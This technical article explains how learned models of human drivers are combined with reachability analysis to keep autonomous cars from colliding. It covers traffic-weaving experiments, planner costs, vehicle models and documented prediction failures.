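# Reachability-based safety assurance for autonomous vehicles that use learned models of other drivers

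## Why predicting other drivers does not make a planner safe

Reachability-based safety assurance is a method for keeping an autonomous car out of collisions when another driver does something the car's software did not predict. It combines a statistical model with a worst-case calculation. Engineers train the model on recordings of people driving. It gives probabilities for what a nearby driver will do next, so the car can merge and negotiate much as people do. The calculation uses reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that works out which situations a moving system can get into. It identifies the situations in which the other driver could force a crash, and a fast controller keeps the car out of them, no matter how low a probability the model gave the other driver's behaviour.

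Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019) describe such a system in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, and they built it into a full-size test car at Stanford University. They call the autonomous car the robot car. The human car is the other vehicle, which a person drives and the software cannot control.

### Traffic weaving

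The chosen problem is traffic weaving. Where a highway on-ramp and off-ramp share a short stretch of road, drivers joining and leaving the highway have to swap lanes before the stretch ends. Two cars travel roughly side by side, each driver wants the other's lane, and nothing determines who goes first.

Schmerling, Leung and colleagues (2017), in *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, recorded 1,105 of these encounters between 19 pairs of drivers in a driving simulator. The drivers could not talk to each other and had 135 metres of straight road, which takes less than five seconds to cover at about 29 m/s (65 mph). When the cars started level and at the same speed, the one in the left lane went in front 38% of the time. A faster car usually went first, but not always. A car that was 2 m/s faster, and far enough back to draw level after one second, went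 first in 86% of trials from the left lane and 93% from the right. If it needed three seconds to draw level, those figures fell to 67% and 76%.

The outcome also depends on what each driver does during the encounter. In one trial of the finished planner, the robot car accelerated and the human braked to let it through. In another, the human kept accelerating and the robot car gave way. Predicting such responses is useful because a planner that ignored them would have to wait for a gap that might never come.

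Engineers usually split the driving software into levels. In the Stanford car, an interaction planner picks a trajectory about three times a second, using the predictions and a simplified description of how cars move. Below it, a tracking controller turns that trajectory into steering and force commands about 100 times a second. The tracking controller has a much better model of tyres and friction but, in the usual design, little or no information about other traffic. Neither level is an obvious place to handle safety. According to Leung and colleagues, planners generally replan too slowly to respond to sudden threats, and low-level controllers use too short a time horizon to anticipate danger.

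### What the planner cannot promise

They give three reasons why a planner with a probabilistic model cannot ensure safety, and the 2017 planner illustrates all of them.

One reason is that safety is only one of several things the planner weighs. The planner of Schmerling and colleagues adds up four terms: a penalty for coming too close to the human car, a penalty for accelerating or braking hard, a penalty for being far from the target lane, and a reward for pulling apart from the other car lengthwise. It averages the total over many sampled human responses and picks the plan with the lowest average. The collision penalty is up to about 9,250 per time step, while the penalty for braking at 3 m/s² is 9. But the planner samples 1,024 futures for each of its most promising plans, so a crash in one of them raises the average for that time step by roughly 9. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash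 therefore counts about as much as moderate braking in that time step. A designer can raise the collision penalty, which will make the car more hesitant, but the planner will still accept a small enough chance of collision when the other terms outweigh it.

The model also has the least data on rare, dangerous actions. The simulator had a speedometer, engine noise and an alarm above 38 m/s to discourage reckless "video game" driving. That makes sense if the aim is to learn how people ordinarily negotiate a lane swap, but it leaves little data on people who swerve without looking. Schmerling and colleagues acknowledge that the robot is "essentially blind to what it has not seen in the data", and they name emergency collision avoidance at a lower level as an important next step.

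Their planner uses multimodal prediction, which assigns probabilities to several distinct futures, such as the other driver yielding or cutting in front. This improves on planning against a single expected response, which they call dangerous, citing an accident report that Google filed in California in February 2016. But it does little to account for very unlikely manoeuvres. If the model gives a manoeuvre a probability of one in 100,000, a batch of 1,024 samples will miss it about 99% of the time.

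A planner can also react too slowly. The 2017 planner compares 4,096 possible action sequences by simulating nearly 100,000 human responses, which takes about 0.25 seconds of every 0.3-second cycle. Meanwhile, the car carries out the part of the plan chosen in the previous cycle. If another driver swerves just after a cycle starts, it can therefore take almost 0.6 seconds for the car to respond. At highway speed, a car travels about 17 metres in that time.

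Faster updating alone would not fix this. In a simulation, Leung and colleagues tried a controller that revised its prediction at every control step, always assuming that the human car would hold its current heading and speed. The human car instead curved into the robot car's lane. Each prediction was slightly too optimistic, so the robot car drifted into a region where the other driver could force a crash, and the two collided. The controller had current information throughout, but it did not account for which positions could leave it unable to avoid a crash.

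### Forward and backward reachability

Reachability analysis can supply that account in two ways. The first uses the human car's forward reachable set, which is every state the car could occupy after a given time under any steering and braking it is physically capable of. A planner that keeps the robot car out of this set throughout its plan is safe whatever the human driver does, and it needs no probabilities.

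The forward reachable set grows too quickly for a planner to avoid all of it in ordinary traffic. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the human car can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s². The distance it covers is half the acceleration times the square of the time, so after two seconds it could be ½ × 4 × 2² = 8 metres to either side, more than two lanes of 3.7 metres. Two cars 1.8 metres wide, each in the middle of adjacent lanes, are 1.9 metres apart, and the human car could cross that gap in just under a second. But a car 4.5 metres long, passing another of the same length while travelling 2 m/s faster, is alongside it for 4.5 seconds, so a plan that avoids the whole forward set cannot include the pass.

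Drivers routinely pass each other safely because they can react. A forward-set planner has to commit to one trajectory that avoids a collision whatever the human car does, as though the robot car could not react over the next few seconds. Leung (2024), in the university course *Decision-Making & Control for Safe Interactive Autonomy*, calls this kind of assumption open-loop, or non-reactive.

Backward reachability starts from collisions and works back in time to find the joint positions and speeds of the two cars from which a worst-case human driver could cause a crash within a given time, however the robot car responds. These states form the backward reachable set, also called the avoid set. The calculation allows the human driver any manoeuvre that the car's engine and tyres permit. The robot car can respond to each move as it sees it, so it can use a different escape for each thing the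 human might do instead of needing one trajectory that is safe against them all. Some ordinary situations still fall inside the set. For example, if the robot car is close behind the human car and moving faster, it may be unable to avoid a crash when the human brakes hard.

Suppose the robot car in the example can accelerate sideways as hard as the human car and has clear road on its far side. If it swerves away at the instant the human car swerves in, the gap never closes. If it responds 0.02 seconds late, which is two cycles of a 100 Hz controller, the human car keeps a sideways speed advantage of only 0.08 m/s and needs more than 20 seconds to make contact. If it responds 0.6 seconds late, the cars touch after about 1.1 seconds, hardly later than if the robot car had done nothing. This arithmetic ignores the time real steering takes to turn. Driving alongside is therefore reasonably safe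 only if the robot car reacts quickly, but the human car's forward set is the same either way.

Backward reachable sets take a lot of computation, but they can be computed in advance. On the road, the controller looks up the stored result for the current state, regardless of which higher-level planner the car uses.

### What forward methods can guarantee

Forward sets grow quickly, but engineers who use them have found good ways to handle this. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, let a car execute a plan only if it passes a check against the forward sets of everyone nearby and ends with a stop in a safe place. If a new plan fails the check, the car keeps following the old one, including its final stop. Leung and colleagues object that forward methods make safety depend on the planner's speed, since even an instantly computed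 set doesn't help a planner that cannot react in time. The stored stop largely answers that objection, at least for behaviour that the earlier check allowed for.

Althoff and Dolan keep the reachable sets small by assuming that other drivers obey the traffic rules until the sensors detect one of them breaking a rule. They tested this on a Cadillac that made 27 double lane changes at 7.5 m/s around a simulated obstacle and oncoming traffic. In one scenario, an oncoming car leaves its lane partway through. The software then stops assuming that this car will keep to its side, and verifies that the Cadillac can stop before the car could reach it. Althoff and Dolan call the resulting guarantee legal safety, meaning that the robot car will not cause a crash if the assumptions hold. Another driver may still hit it, and no method can rule that out. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle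 Safety Assessment* (2022) notes that if every driver in dense traffic were trying to ram the robot car, it would probably have a collision every few seconds.

In 2014, verifying a 7.5-second manoeuvre took 4.2 seconds, much longer than the 0.1 seconds or so that Althoff and Dolan wanted for emergencies such as a child stepping into the street. A later design by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, took 14 to 16 milliseconds in two simulated scenarios. It verifies only the first part of the planner's trajectory, followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre that the car stores, and it works with any planner, including one that uses machine learning. *SanDRA* (2025) uses the same family of methods to check driving decisions made by a large language model, and guarantees no collisions as long as other road users follow the rules it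 assumes.

The horizon is short because the forward sets may block the entire drivable area over long horizons, as Pek and colleagues acknowledge. But it must last until the car reaches a safe state. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that gentler emergency braking therefore requires a longer horizon, which means larger sets and more rejected plans. As a compromise, it uses emergency braking at 4 m/s², at which a car travelling at 29 m/s needs more than seven seconds to stop.

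Another approach computes the forward set of the robot car's own motion. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues, 2019) computes in advance everywhere the robot could be while following each of a family of trajectories, allowing for tracking errors. Each trajectory ends in a stop. On the road, the planner discards every trajectory whose set would touch the predicted position of an obstacle and picks the best of the rest. If it finds none in time, the robot carries out the stop from its previous plan. The paper proves that the robot is never at fault, which means that it never touches an obstacle while moving. A stationary robot is never at fault under this definition, even if it has stopped in a merging lane and never merges.

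The proof also takes the predictions as given. They must contain every obstacle at every moment, with a margin, and Vaskov and colleagues expressly leave the problem of producing such predictions to others. Under these assumptions, the planner did well in thousands of simulations and on two small machines, a Segway and an electric vehicle limited to 5 m/s. In *Not-at-Fault Driving in Traffic* (Vaskov, Larson and colleagues, 2019), a refined version made unprotected left turns across busy simulated intersections and caused no at-fault collisions. There is less evidence for full-size cars. *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model* (2019) reports ten successful laps of a simulated 1 km track at up to 15 m/s, with stationary obstacles.

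To plan a pass, forward methods that predict other cars assume that drivers keep to their lanes. That assumption doesn't hold in traffic weaving, where both drivers are signalling that they are about to change lanes. Without it, the human car's forward reachable set extends into the next lane within about a second. The robot car then can't edge towards the lane line, which is how drivers settle who goes first in practice. Leung and colleagues chose backward reachability largely because it lets the robot car move towards the other lane for as long as it can still avoid a collision.

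## Training and using a learned model of other drivers

The interaction planner in the Stanford test car came from Schmerling and colleagues. It uses a neural network to predict what the human driver will do and a search to score the robot car's possible plans against those predictions.

### The training data

The network is trained only on the 1,105 simulator trials of traffic weaving. Each trial lasts about five seconds, or 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. The network predicts the next 1.5 seconds, or 15 steps, so each trial has about 35 steps to predict from. Either of the two drivers can be treated as the human, which gives 1,105 × 35 × 2, or about 77,000 training examples.

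That figure overstates the variety in the data, because neighbouring examples are a tenth of a second apart and nearly identical. The data consist of 2,210 recordings, each of one driver, and at most 38 people drove in them. If a manoeuvre occurs in one recording in 10,000, there is about a 20% chance that it appears in the data at all.

The trials include ordinary disagreements about who goes first. The table gives the full results for cars that started at different speeds. It shows the share of trials in which the car in the left lane passed in front, grouped by how long the faster car needed to draw level.

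| Time until the cars draw level | Left-lane car 2 m/s slower | Left-lane car 2 m/s faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 7.2% | 85.7% |
| 2 seconds | 13.1% | 76.2% |
| 3 seconds | 23.6% | 66.7% |

A model that predicted a single average response would do badly on data like this. If half the drivers in some situation brake and half accelerate, the model would predict a steady speed, which none of them held. *Multimodal Deep Generative Models for Trajectory Prediction* (Ivanovic, Leung and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial from the same group, gives the example of two pedestrians walking towards each other. Each may pass on the left or the right, and a model that averaged the two paths would predict a collision.

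### How the network makes a prediction

The network is a conditional variational autoencoder. "Conditional" means that it gives the probability of an output, y, given an input, x. Here y is the human car's acceleration, lengthwise and sideways, over the next 1.5 seconds. The input x combines the positions, speeds and accelerations of both cars during the encounter so far with a candidate plan for the robot car over the same 1.5 seconds. Including the plan lets the planner compare how the human might respond to the robot car accelerating or braking.

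Between input and output sits a latent variable z, a label that appears nowhere in the data and that the network learns to use for itself. It can take 25 values. Each stands for a broad type of behaviour, such as speeding up or slowing down, although nothing in the training forces a value to have a meaning that a person would recognise. The full prediction is a weighted sum over these values:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) · p(z | x), summed over all values of z.

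To draw one possible future, the program first picks a value of z according to the probabilities p(z | x), which the network's encoder computes. At each time step, the decoder then produces a Gaussian mixture, a probability distribution made of several bell curves, and the program draws an acceleration from it. The decoder is a recurrent network, so it uses that acceleration to produce the next step's distribution. After 15 steps, the program uses simple equations of motion to turn the accelerations into a path.

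The step-by-step sampling allows for variation within one type of behaviour. Without it, the network would need separate values of z for two drivers who brake 0.1 seconds apart. Schmerling and colleagues compared three versions on a driver who was about to stop accelerating. All three predicted that the acceleration would end, but the version without variation from step to step could not reproduce a foot coming quickly off the pedal. Adding z improved the fit to unseen trials only slightly, but it sorted the predictions into groups that a person can inspect. Ivanovic and colleagues report that the network gives significant probability to only a few of the 25 values of z at a time.

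Training adjusts the network to make the recorded futures as probable as possible. Computing that probability directly is inefficient, because most values of z have little to do with any given recording. A third network, q, therefore looks at the true future during training and proposes the values of z that probably produced it. The loss for one example is

L = −E[log p(y | x, z)] + KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x)),

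where E is the average over values of z drawn from q. The first term is large when the decoder gives the true future a low probability. The second measures how far the encoder's guess about z, made without seeing the future, differs from the guess made with it. On the road there is no true future to look at, so q drops out.

This loss evaluates the network only on events in the recordings. If no recording contains a sudden swerve, giving one a probability of almost zero does not increase the loss.

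Conditioning on the robot car's plan creates another difficulty. Ivanovic and colleagues warn that models trained on recorded data may not distinguish correlation from causation. For example, if drivers in the recordings often accelerated because they saw the other car already giving way, a network trained on those recordings may predict that accelerating makes the other car give way. A planner that relies on this prediction will accelerate in front of drivers who do not intend to give way. One remedy they list is a safety controller beneath the planner.

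### Searching for a plan

The search divides the 1.5 seconds into five windows of 0.3 seconds. In each window the robot car has eight possible actions, since it can hold its speed, accelerate at 4 m/s², or brake at 3 or 6 m/s², while steering towards the left or right lane. The first window is already under way when the search begins, so the planner chooses actions only for the other four, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sequences.

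It scores them in two rounds. First it draws 16 human responses to each sequence, about 65,500 in total, and averages the cost. It keeps the 32 sequences with the lowest averages, draws 1,024 responses to each of them, and selects the best.

In one example, the planner compared braking with accelerating hard. The network predicted that the human would probably accelerate and pass in front if the robot car braked, and would probably let the robot car through if it accelerated hard. The planner chose to do neither yet, because waiting scored better and there was still time to see what the human would do.

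The table gives the planner's four cost terms for each 0.1-second step.

| Term | Cost per step |
|---|---|
| Near-collision | 1,000 × (9.25 − distance between the cars' centres in metres), if the centres are within 8 m lengthwise and 2 m sideways; otherwise zero |
| Acceleration | the square of the lengthwise acceleration in m/s² |
| Lane change | 300 per metre from the centre of the target lane at the start of the road, rising to 500 |
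| Separation | a reward of up to 100 if the cars are moving apart lengthwise |

The paper prints the lane-change term with a minus sign, which would reward the car for staying out of its target lane. The text describes the term as a cost, so the sign must be a mistake.

Schmerling and colleagues call their cost function "rather ad hoc", and its near-collision term can penalise a near miss more than contact. The term assigns a cost of about 7,250 per step to two cars driving abreast 20 centimetres apart, but only 4,750 when one 4.5-metre car touches the bumper of another the same length. More importantly, the term only adds a penalty, whereas a constraint would rule out every plan that violated it.

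### What a rare swerve costs

An invented example with the paper's constants shows how easily the other terms can outweigh the near-collision penalty. The two cars are level near the start of the road, and the robot car is choosing between two plans. In the first, it moves half a metre towards the target lane and is that much closer for the last ten of the 15 steps. In the second, it stays where it is.

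Edging over saves 0.5 × 300 = 150 per step. The planner discounts by a factor of 0.9 for each step into the future, so the saving over those ten steps is about 520.

Suppose that in one future out of 1,000 the human swerves, and that the cars then touch during the last five steps if the robot car has edged over, but not if it has stayed put. With their centres 1.75 metres apart, the penalty is 7,500 per step, or about 9,600 in total after discounting. At a probability of one in 1,000, this adds 9.6 to the expected cost of edging over. The planner still edges over, because the expected cost of doing so is more than 500 lower than that of staying put. The swerve would need a probability above 5% to change the decision.

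Part of the reason is the short horizon. The planner counts half a second of contact and nothing after that, so it assigns no penalty to a crash that begins 1.6 seconds from now. Schmerling and colleagues kept the horizon short because they thought it hard to trust predictions of an interaction much further ahead. That is reasonable, but it makes the penalty for a crash depend on when the crash starts.

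The calculation also assumes that the planner estimates the probability correctly, and 16 samples are far too few for that. A swerve with a probability of one in 1,000 will be missing from about 98% of the first-round batches. In the other 2%, a single crash adds about 600 to the batch's average, which will probably eliminate the plan. So among equally risky plans, the first round tends to keep the ones whose samples happened not to include the crash. The second round's 1,024 samples still miss the swerve 36% of the time.

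A designer could turn the penalty into a constraint by rejecting any plan in which a sampled future contains a collision. That would make the planner more cautious about the swerves it samples, but it still wouldn't account for swerves missing from the samples.

There is little evidence on how the planner performs across many encounters. Schmerling and colleagues describe a handful of trials with a person in the simulator and give no collision rate, arguing that good behaviour in traffic weaving is nearly impossible to quantify. They concede that traffic weaving may not need such powerful tools, but they chose the method because it could later use more information, such as a driver's gestures.

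### The Google car and the bus

Schmerling and colleagues argue against planning around one expected response, citing a report of a collision in Mountain View, California, on 14 February 2016. *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016) reprints the description Google filed with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. A self-driving Lexus had moved to the right of a wide lane to turn right, but sandbags blocked its path. It waited for a few cars to pass, then pulled back towards the centre of the lane at less than 2 mph and hit the side of a bus travelling at about 15 mph. Nobody was injured.

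The filing mentions only the test driver, who saw the bus about three seconds earlier and believed it would slow or stop. *Scenes from the streets* (2016), which Google's project (now Waymo) published that month, reports that the software had also detected the bus and "predicted that it would yield to us because we were ahead of it". Google accepted some responsibility and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield.

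The collision is weaker evidence for multimodal prediction than it first seems. Neither account describes how many outcomes the software considered. The arithmetic above suggests that a planner that gave the bus a 95% chance of yielding might well have pulled out too. The test driver, who presumably knew that buses don't always yield, made the same mistake as the car. Google's correction made the probabilities more accurate for one class of vehicle.

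### What has replaced the 2017 model

Transformers trained on far more data have now replaced recurrent autoencoders trained on a thousand trials. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models at Waymo, the robotaxi company, that work much like language models. They divide movement into a fixed vocabulary of small displacements, called motion tokens. A transformer repeatedly predicts the next token for each of eight road users from everything that all eight have done so far. Given five seconds of history, it predicts the next 11 seconds. The training data come from 447,000 hours of driving and contain 541 million examples, about 7,000 times as many as the Stanford network had.

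The predictions improved steadily with more computing power for training. To test driving as well as prediction, Baniodeh and colleagues adapted the models to plan for the autonomous car alone and ran them in 30-second simulations with other road users, some of which could react. The number of failures also fell with more computing power for training. Failures included collisions that the car caused and cases where it drove much further or much less far than the human driver had in the same situation, so the result doesn't give a collision rate.

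In this experiment, the model samples 128 trajectories for the car, and the program picks the one closest on average to all the others, with an adjustment for progress along the route. The program does not weigh penalties as the Stanford one does, and it has no separate penalty for collisions. Any caution the car shows comes from imitating careful drivers, and the program is unlikely to choose a response that appears in only a few of the 128 samples.

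The prediction error may also have a lower limit. Baniodeh and colleagues found that a curve levelling off at a constant fitted their results significantly better than one that kept falling. The constant could reflect real unpredictability, since people in the same situation do different things. It could also come from the limited dataset, overlapping examples or details missing from the model's input. They did not determine the cause.

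Newer systems combine the tasks further. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single foundation model that predicts what other road users will do, generates the car's trajectory and produces signals for checking that trajectory. One component draws on Google's Gemini model to interpret rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Researchers are also developing vision-language-action models (VLAs), which combine image and language processing with driving. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) has such models generate six candidate trajectories for the car over 6.4 seconds and compares them with what the car did. The test clips include 262 chosen to be unlike the training data. Because this comparison uses recordings, it can't show how another driver would have responded to a different trajectory.

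### Errors in rare and unfamiliar situations

The 2017 model could not account for events missing from its data. This problem should be less severe today because much larger datasets contain many more unusual events. In *ControlledShifts*, the best recent measurement of how much of the problem remains, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) trained four well-known prediction models on different portions of about 45,000 scenes from a public Waymo dataset. When they split the scenes at random, errors were on average less than 1% higher on the test scenes than on the validation scenes. They then ranked the scenes by how much danger other road users posed to the autonomous car, and kept the top 15% out of training.

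On those scenes, the models' collision rates were 21% to 45% higher than on the familiar ones. A collision here means that a predicted path comes within 0.25 metres of where another road user actually went, so it indicates a bad prediction, not a crash. For Wayformer, which predicted positions most accurately of the four, the rate rose from 5.2% to 6.6%. Its error in the final position, the usual measure of accuracy, rose by only 11%, which would have made the problem look smaller. Three of the four models, including Wayformer, also had higher collision rates than a simple model that was given no information about the road or the other vehicles.

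The models in this test date from 2021 to 2023 and were trained on 45,000 scenes, a small set by Waymo's standards. More data might well shrink the gap. On the other hand, the scenes that Navarro and colleagues held out are the riskier part of ordinary traffic, and few of them are likely to involve bizarre driving.

A model's errors can also increase when it is tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on. In *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026), such a change raised one model's error by 0.279 metres, or 61.5%. But in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Wayformer and another of the four models, MTR, did well on datasets they weren't trained on, which the paper attributes to sufficient training data. A new dataset mostly means new roads and different sensors, so a model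 that does well on one can still fail to predict a driver who behaves strangely.

*Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives an example of the second kind of failure. Its model is designed for rare events and correctly predicted a right turn after abrupt braking. But when a car unexpectedly reversed on a two-way road, the model still predicted that it would drive forwards.

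Developers are trying to fill such gaps with better data. *nuReasoning* (2026) uses a Gemini model to search driving logs for rare events, with a category for abnormal driving that includes cut-ins, swerves and wrong-way driving. Waymo (2026) has built a simulator in which engineers can change the behaviour of other road users to create encounters that no car has recorded. Both methods should make rare manoeuvres more common in training data, but neither gives a bound on what a driver might do.

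Prediction errors still cause crashes on public roads. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. No one was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox told the US road safety regulator that when a car crept out of a driveway and then stopped, its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi might then plan its path around the predicted movement, and above 40 mph it could be unable to correct the mistake in time. This is the reverse of the error in the Google collision, where the software expected the other vehicle to give way but it kept going. Nine days after the crash, Zoox had new software in all its vehicles on public roads. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

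## Choosing the vehicle models and the limits on the other driver

To compute the backward reachable set, engineers have to write equations for how each car moves, set limits on how hard each can steer, brake and accelerate, and define a collision. The set doesn't depend on a prediction model, so mistakes like the one behind the Zoox crash cannot affect it. But the guarantee covers only the cars as modeled. If a real driver can do something that the limits rule out, or the robot car can't do something that they allow, the cars may crash even though the calculation was correct.

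### Describing two cars at once

Whether two cars collide depends on where they are relative to each other, wherever they are on the map. Leung and colleagues therefore use a relative state, which describes the human car from the robot car's point of view. Suppose the robot car is at (X_R, Y_R) with heading ψ_R, and the human car is at (X_H, Y_H) with heading ψ_H. Then

x = (X_H − X_R) cos ψ_R + (Y_H − Y_R) sin ψ_R

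y = −(X_H − X_R) sin ψ_R + (Y_H − Y_R) cos ψ_R

ψ = ψ_H − ψ_R.

Here x is how far the human car is ahead of the robot car, y is how far it is to the left, and ψ is the angle between their headings.

Differentiating x shows how it changes over time. Part of the change comes from the cars' own movement. The human car's speed v_H adds v_H cos ψ along the robot car's forward axis, and the robot car's forward speed U subtracts from that. The rest comes from the axes themselves, which turn with the robot car at its yaw rate r, the rate at which its heading changes. The same steps for y and ψ give

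dx/dt = v_H cos ψ − U + r y

dy/dt = v_H sin ψ − W − r x

dψ/dt = ω − r,

where W is the robot car's sideways speed and ω is the human car's yaw rate. For example, if the robot car turns left at 0.1 radians per second (about 6 degrees) and the human car is 15 metres straight ahead, the term −r x moves the human car to the right at 1.5 m/s in the robot car's view, even if it is driving perfectly straight.

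The model keeps the two cars' speeds separate, because using only their difference would lose information. The difference is zero whether both cars are doing 5 m/s or 12 m/s, but stopping from 12 m/s takes almost six times the distance.

### The seven-state model

Describing the two cars in this model separately takes ten numbers, six for the robot car and four for the human car. Using relative position and heading instead reduces these to seven: x, y, ψ, U, W, r and v_H. The reduction matters because the computation grows steeply with each extra number.

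The robot car follows a single-track model, also called a bicycle model, which replaces each pair of wheels with one wheel on the car's centre line. Its controls are the steering angle and the lengthwise force on the tyres. The model must include W and r because a car in a hard turn doesn't travel exactly where its wheels point. Its tyres slip slightly as they produce sideways force, and its body takes time to start rotating.

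Braking and steering use the same grip. The largest sideways force a tyre can produce is √(μ²F_z² − F_x²), where μ is the coefficient of friction, F_z is the load on the tyre and F_x is the lengthwise force. A tyre that uses 80% of its grip for braking therefore has 60% left for cornering. Since μ is fixed in the equations, a set of unsafe states computed for a dry road would be too small for an icy one.

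The human-driven car follows a much simpler unicycle model. It always moves in the direction it is pointing, and its driver controls its acceleration and yaw rate directly. It can therefore switch instantly from driving straight to turning sharply, which no real car can do. Leung and colleagues accept this unrealistic agility partly to reduce the number of state variables and partly as a deliberate safety margin.

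Another simplification reduces safety by assuming that the robot car can switch instantly to any steering angle up to 18 degrees. The test car's steering turns at only about 20 degrees per second, so going from straight ahead to full lock takes about 0.9 seconds. In the earlier example of two cars in adjacent lanes, a swerving human-driven car could almost cross the gap in that time.

The set is therefore too cautious about the human car and not cautious enough about the robot car, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Modeling how quickly each car can change its turning would address the problem directly, but it would take eight or nine states. Leung and colleagues doubted that they could compute the set for a model that large without better methods or a very coarse approximation.

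### Models with five states

Later studies mostly use smaller models. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2020) keeps the unicycle for the human car but uses a kinematic bicycle model for the robot car. The steering angle and speed in this model immediately determine the car's direction of travel and yaw rate, so W and r are no longer needed as states. *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the same five states.

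A kinematic model leaves out tyre forces, so it has no built-in limit on grip. With the Stanford car's dimensions, steering at 18 degrees while travelling at 12 m/s would produce a sideways acceleration of about 16 m/s², or 1.6 g, which is more than ordinary road tyres can provide. Unless the designer lowers the steering limit at higher speeds, the calculation will include escape manoeuvres that would make the real car skid. Li and colleagues do limit the robot car to the same acceleration and turning ability as the human car.

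*Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (Wang, Leung and Pavone, 2020) simplifies the other car further by letting its driver choose its heading directly, so the car can turn instantly. For example, with an illustrative heading limit of 10 degrees from the direction of the road, a car travelling at 20 m/s can immediately start moving sideways at 3.5 m/s. Wang and colleagues wanted the other cars to be more agile than the robot car, to add some caution. They also keep the axes fixed to the road, so the fifth state is the robot car's own heading.

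| Study | States | Robot car | Human car | What the model leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leung and colleagues | 7 | Single-track, with tyre slip | Unicycle | Time to turn the robot car's steering |
| Li and colleagues; Tian and colleagues | 5 | Kinematic bicycle | Unicycle | The same, plus tyre slip and the trade-off between braking and cornering |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 | Unicycle | Heading changes instantly | The same as the other five-state models, plus the time the human car needs to turn |

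The studies that use a five-state model tested their methods in simulation or on recorded traffic. In this line of work, only the seven-state model has been used to control a full-size car.

### Equal limits and an unlimited horizon

The seven-state model gives both cars the same limits on power, steering and friction. The Stanford car has a mass of 1,964 kg. It can apply up to 16,794 newtons of braking force and 5,600 newtons of driving force, so it can brake at about 8.6 m/s² and accelerate at about 2.9 m/s². The calculation lets the human driver brake or accelerate just as hard at any moment.

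Giving both cars the same limits makes it possible to compute the set over an unlimited time horizon. Suppose a human car is behind a robot car on a single-lane road with no room to swerve. The human car is travelling at 12 m/s, the top speed of both cars, and the robot car at 8 m/s. If the robot car accelerates at 2.9 m/s², it reaches 12 m/s after 1.4 seconds. By then the human car has gained 2.8 metres, and it can gain no more. A starting gap of three metres is therefore safe indefinitely, and extending the horizon beyond 1.4 seconds adds no new states to the set.

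If the human car's top speed is 13 m/s, it keeps gaining a metre on the robot car every second, so each extra second of horizon makes another metre of road unsafe. With no time limit, every gap is unsafe. Better brakes on the human car matter less. If the human car is in front and can brake harder than the robot car, the unsafe set is larger, but its size is still limited because both cars eventually stop.

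On an open road both cars can also turn, and the argument is less exact. Leung and colleagues reason that a human car with no more speed or control than the robot car can never catch the robot car if it starts far enough away. Their human car can turn more abruptly, but they expect the argument to hold because that advantage is short-lived. They did not prove this for their model. Instead, they extended the horizon until the set appeared to stop growing, and used the result as the set for an unlimited horizon.

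Many real cars are faster than a given robot car or grip the road better. The reachable set may then keep growing as the time horizon lengthens, so Leung and colleagues suggest choosing a finite horizon that suits the encounter. Wang and colleagues, for example, use three seconds.

A five-second set gives a weaker guarantee. Outside it, the robot car can avoid a collision for the next five seconds, but it may end up somewhere from which a crash is unavoidable. One second later, the car may have only four guaranteed seconds left. This may be acceptable for traffic weaving, because the whole encounter takes less than five seconds at highway speed. The guarantee would be much less useful against a faster car that followed the robot car for several minutes.

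### Measuring a collision

The calculation also needs to assign each relative state a number, which must be zero or less when the cars are in collision. Leung and colleagues use the distance between two rectangles, one around each car. When the rectangles overlap, this distance is negative and its magnitude is the depth of the overlap. This makes the value function V easy to interpret, since a value of −0.3 means that the cars will overlap by 30 centimetres if the human does everything to cause a crash and the robot car does everything to avoid one.

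Li and colleagues draw a single rectangle around the robot car and count a collision whenever the human car's position falls inside it. This is simpler, but it ignores the human car's angle. To include every possible contact, the rectangle has to be large enough for a car at any angle, so it also includes some near misses.

Neither measure accounts for how severe a crash would be. A bump from behind at a speed difference of 1 m/s and a head-on crash at a closing speed of 20 m/s get the same score if the overlap is the same, although the second has 400 times the energy to absorb. Leung and colleagues propose scoring collisions by kinetic energy or some other measure of severity. The controller would then favor a slower crash or a glancing blow when it could not rule out a collision.

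Changing the score in this way changes what the robot car does once it is inside the backward reachable set. The set itself stays the same, provided that the same positions still count as collisions. The change in behavior could matter a great deal on a crowded road, where the car may be unable to stay outside the set of every car around it.

### From physical limits to reasonable behaviour

The limits on the human driver strongly affect the size of the set. Tian and colleagues computed the set with the human car's full physical limits and compared it with 15 recorded encounters between pairs of cars at a roundabout. All 15 encounters were safe, but the cars entered the set in every one. This is a small sample from one roundabout, but a controller that intervened every time two cars met there would be of little use.

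Assuming that the other driver has fewer options can make the set smaller, and never larger. But the guarantee stops holding as soon as the driver does something outside those options.

The simplest such assumption is that the other car keeps its current speed and heading. This lets the robot car drive very close to other cars, but the assumption fails as soon as one of them brakes or turns, as in the simulated crash described earlier.

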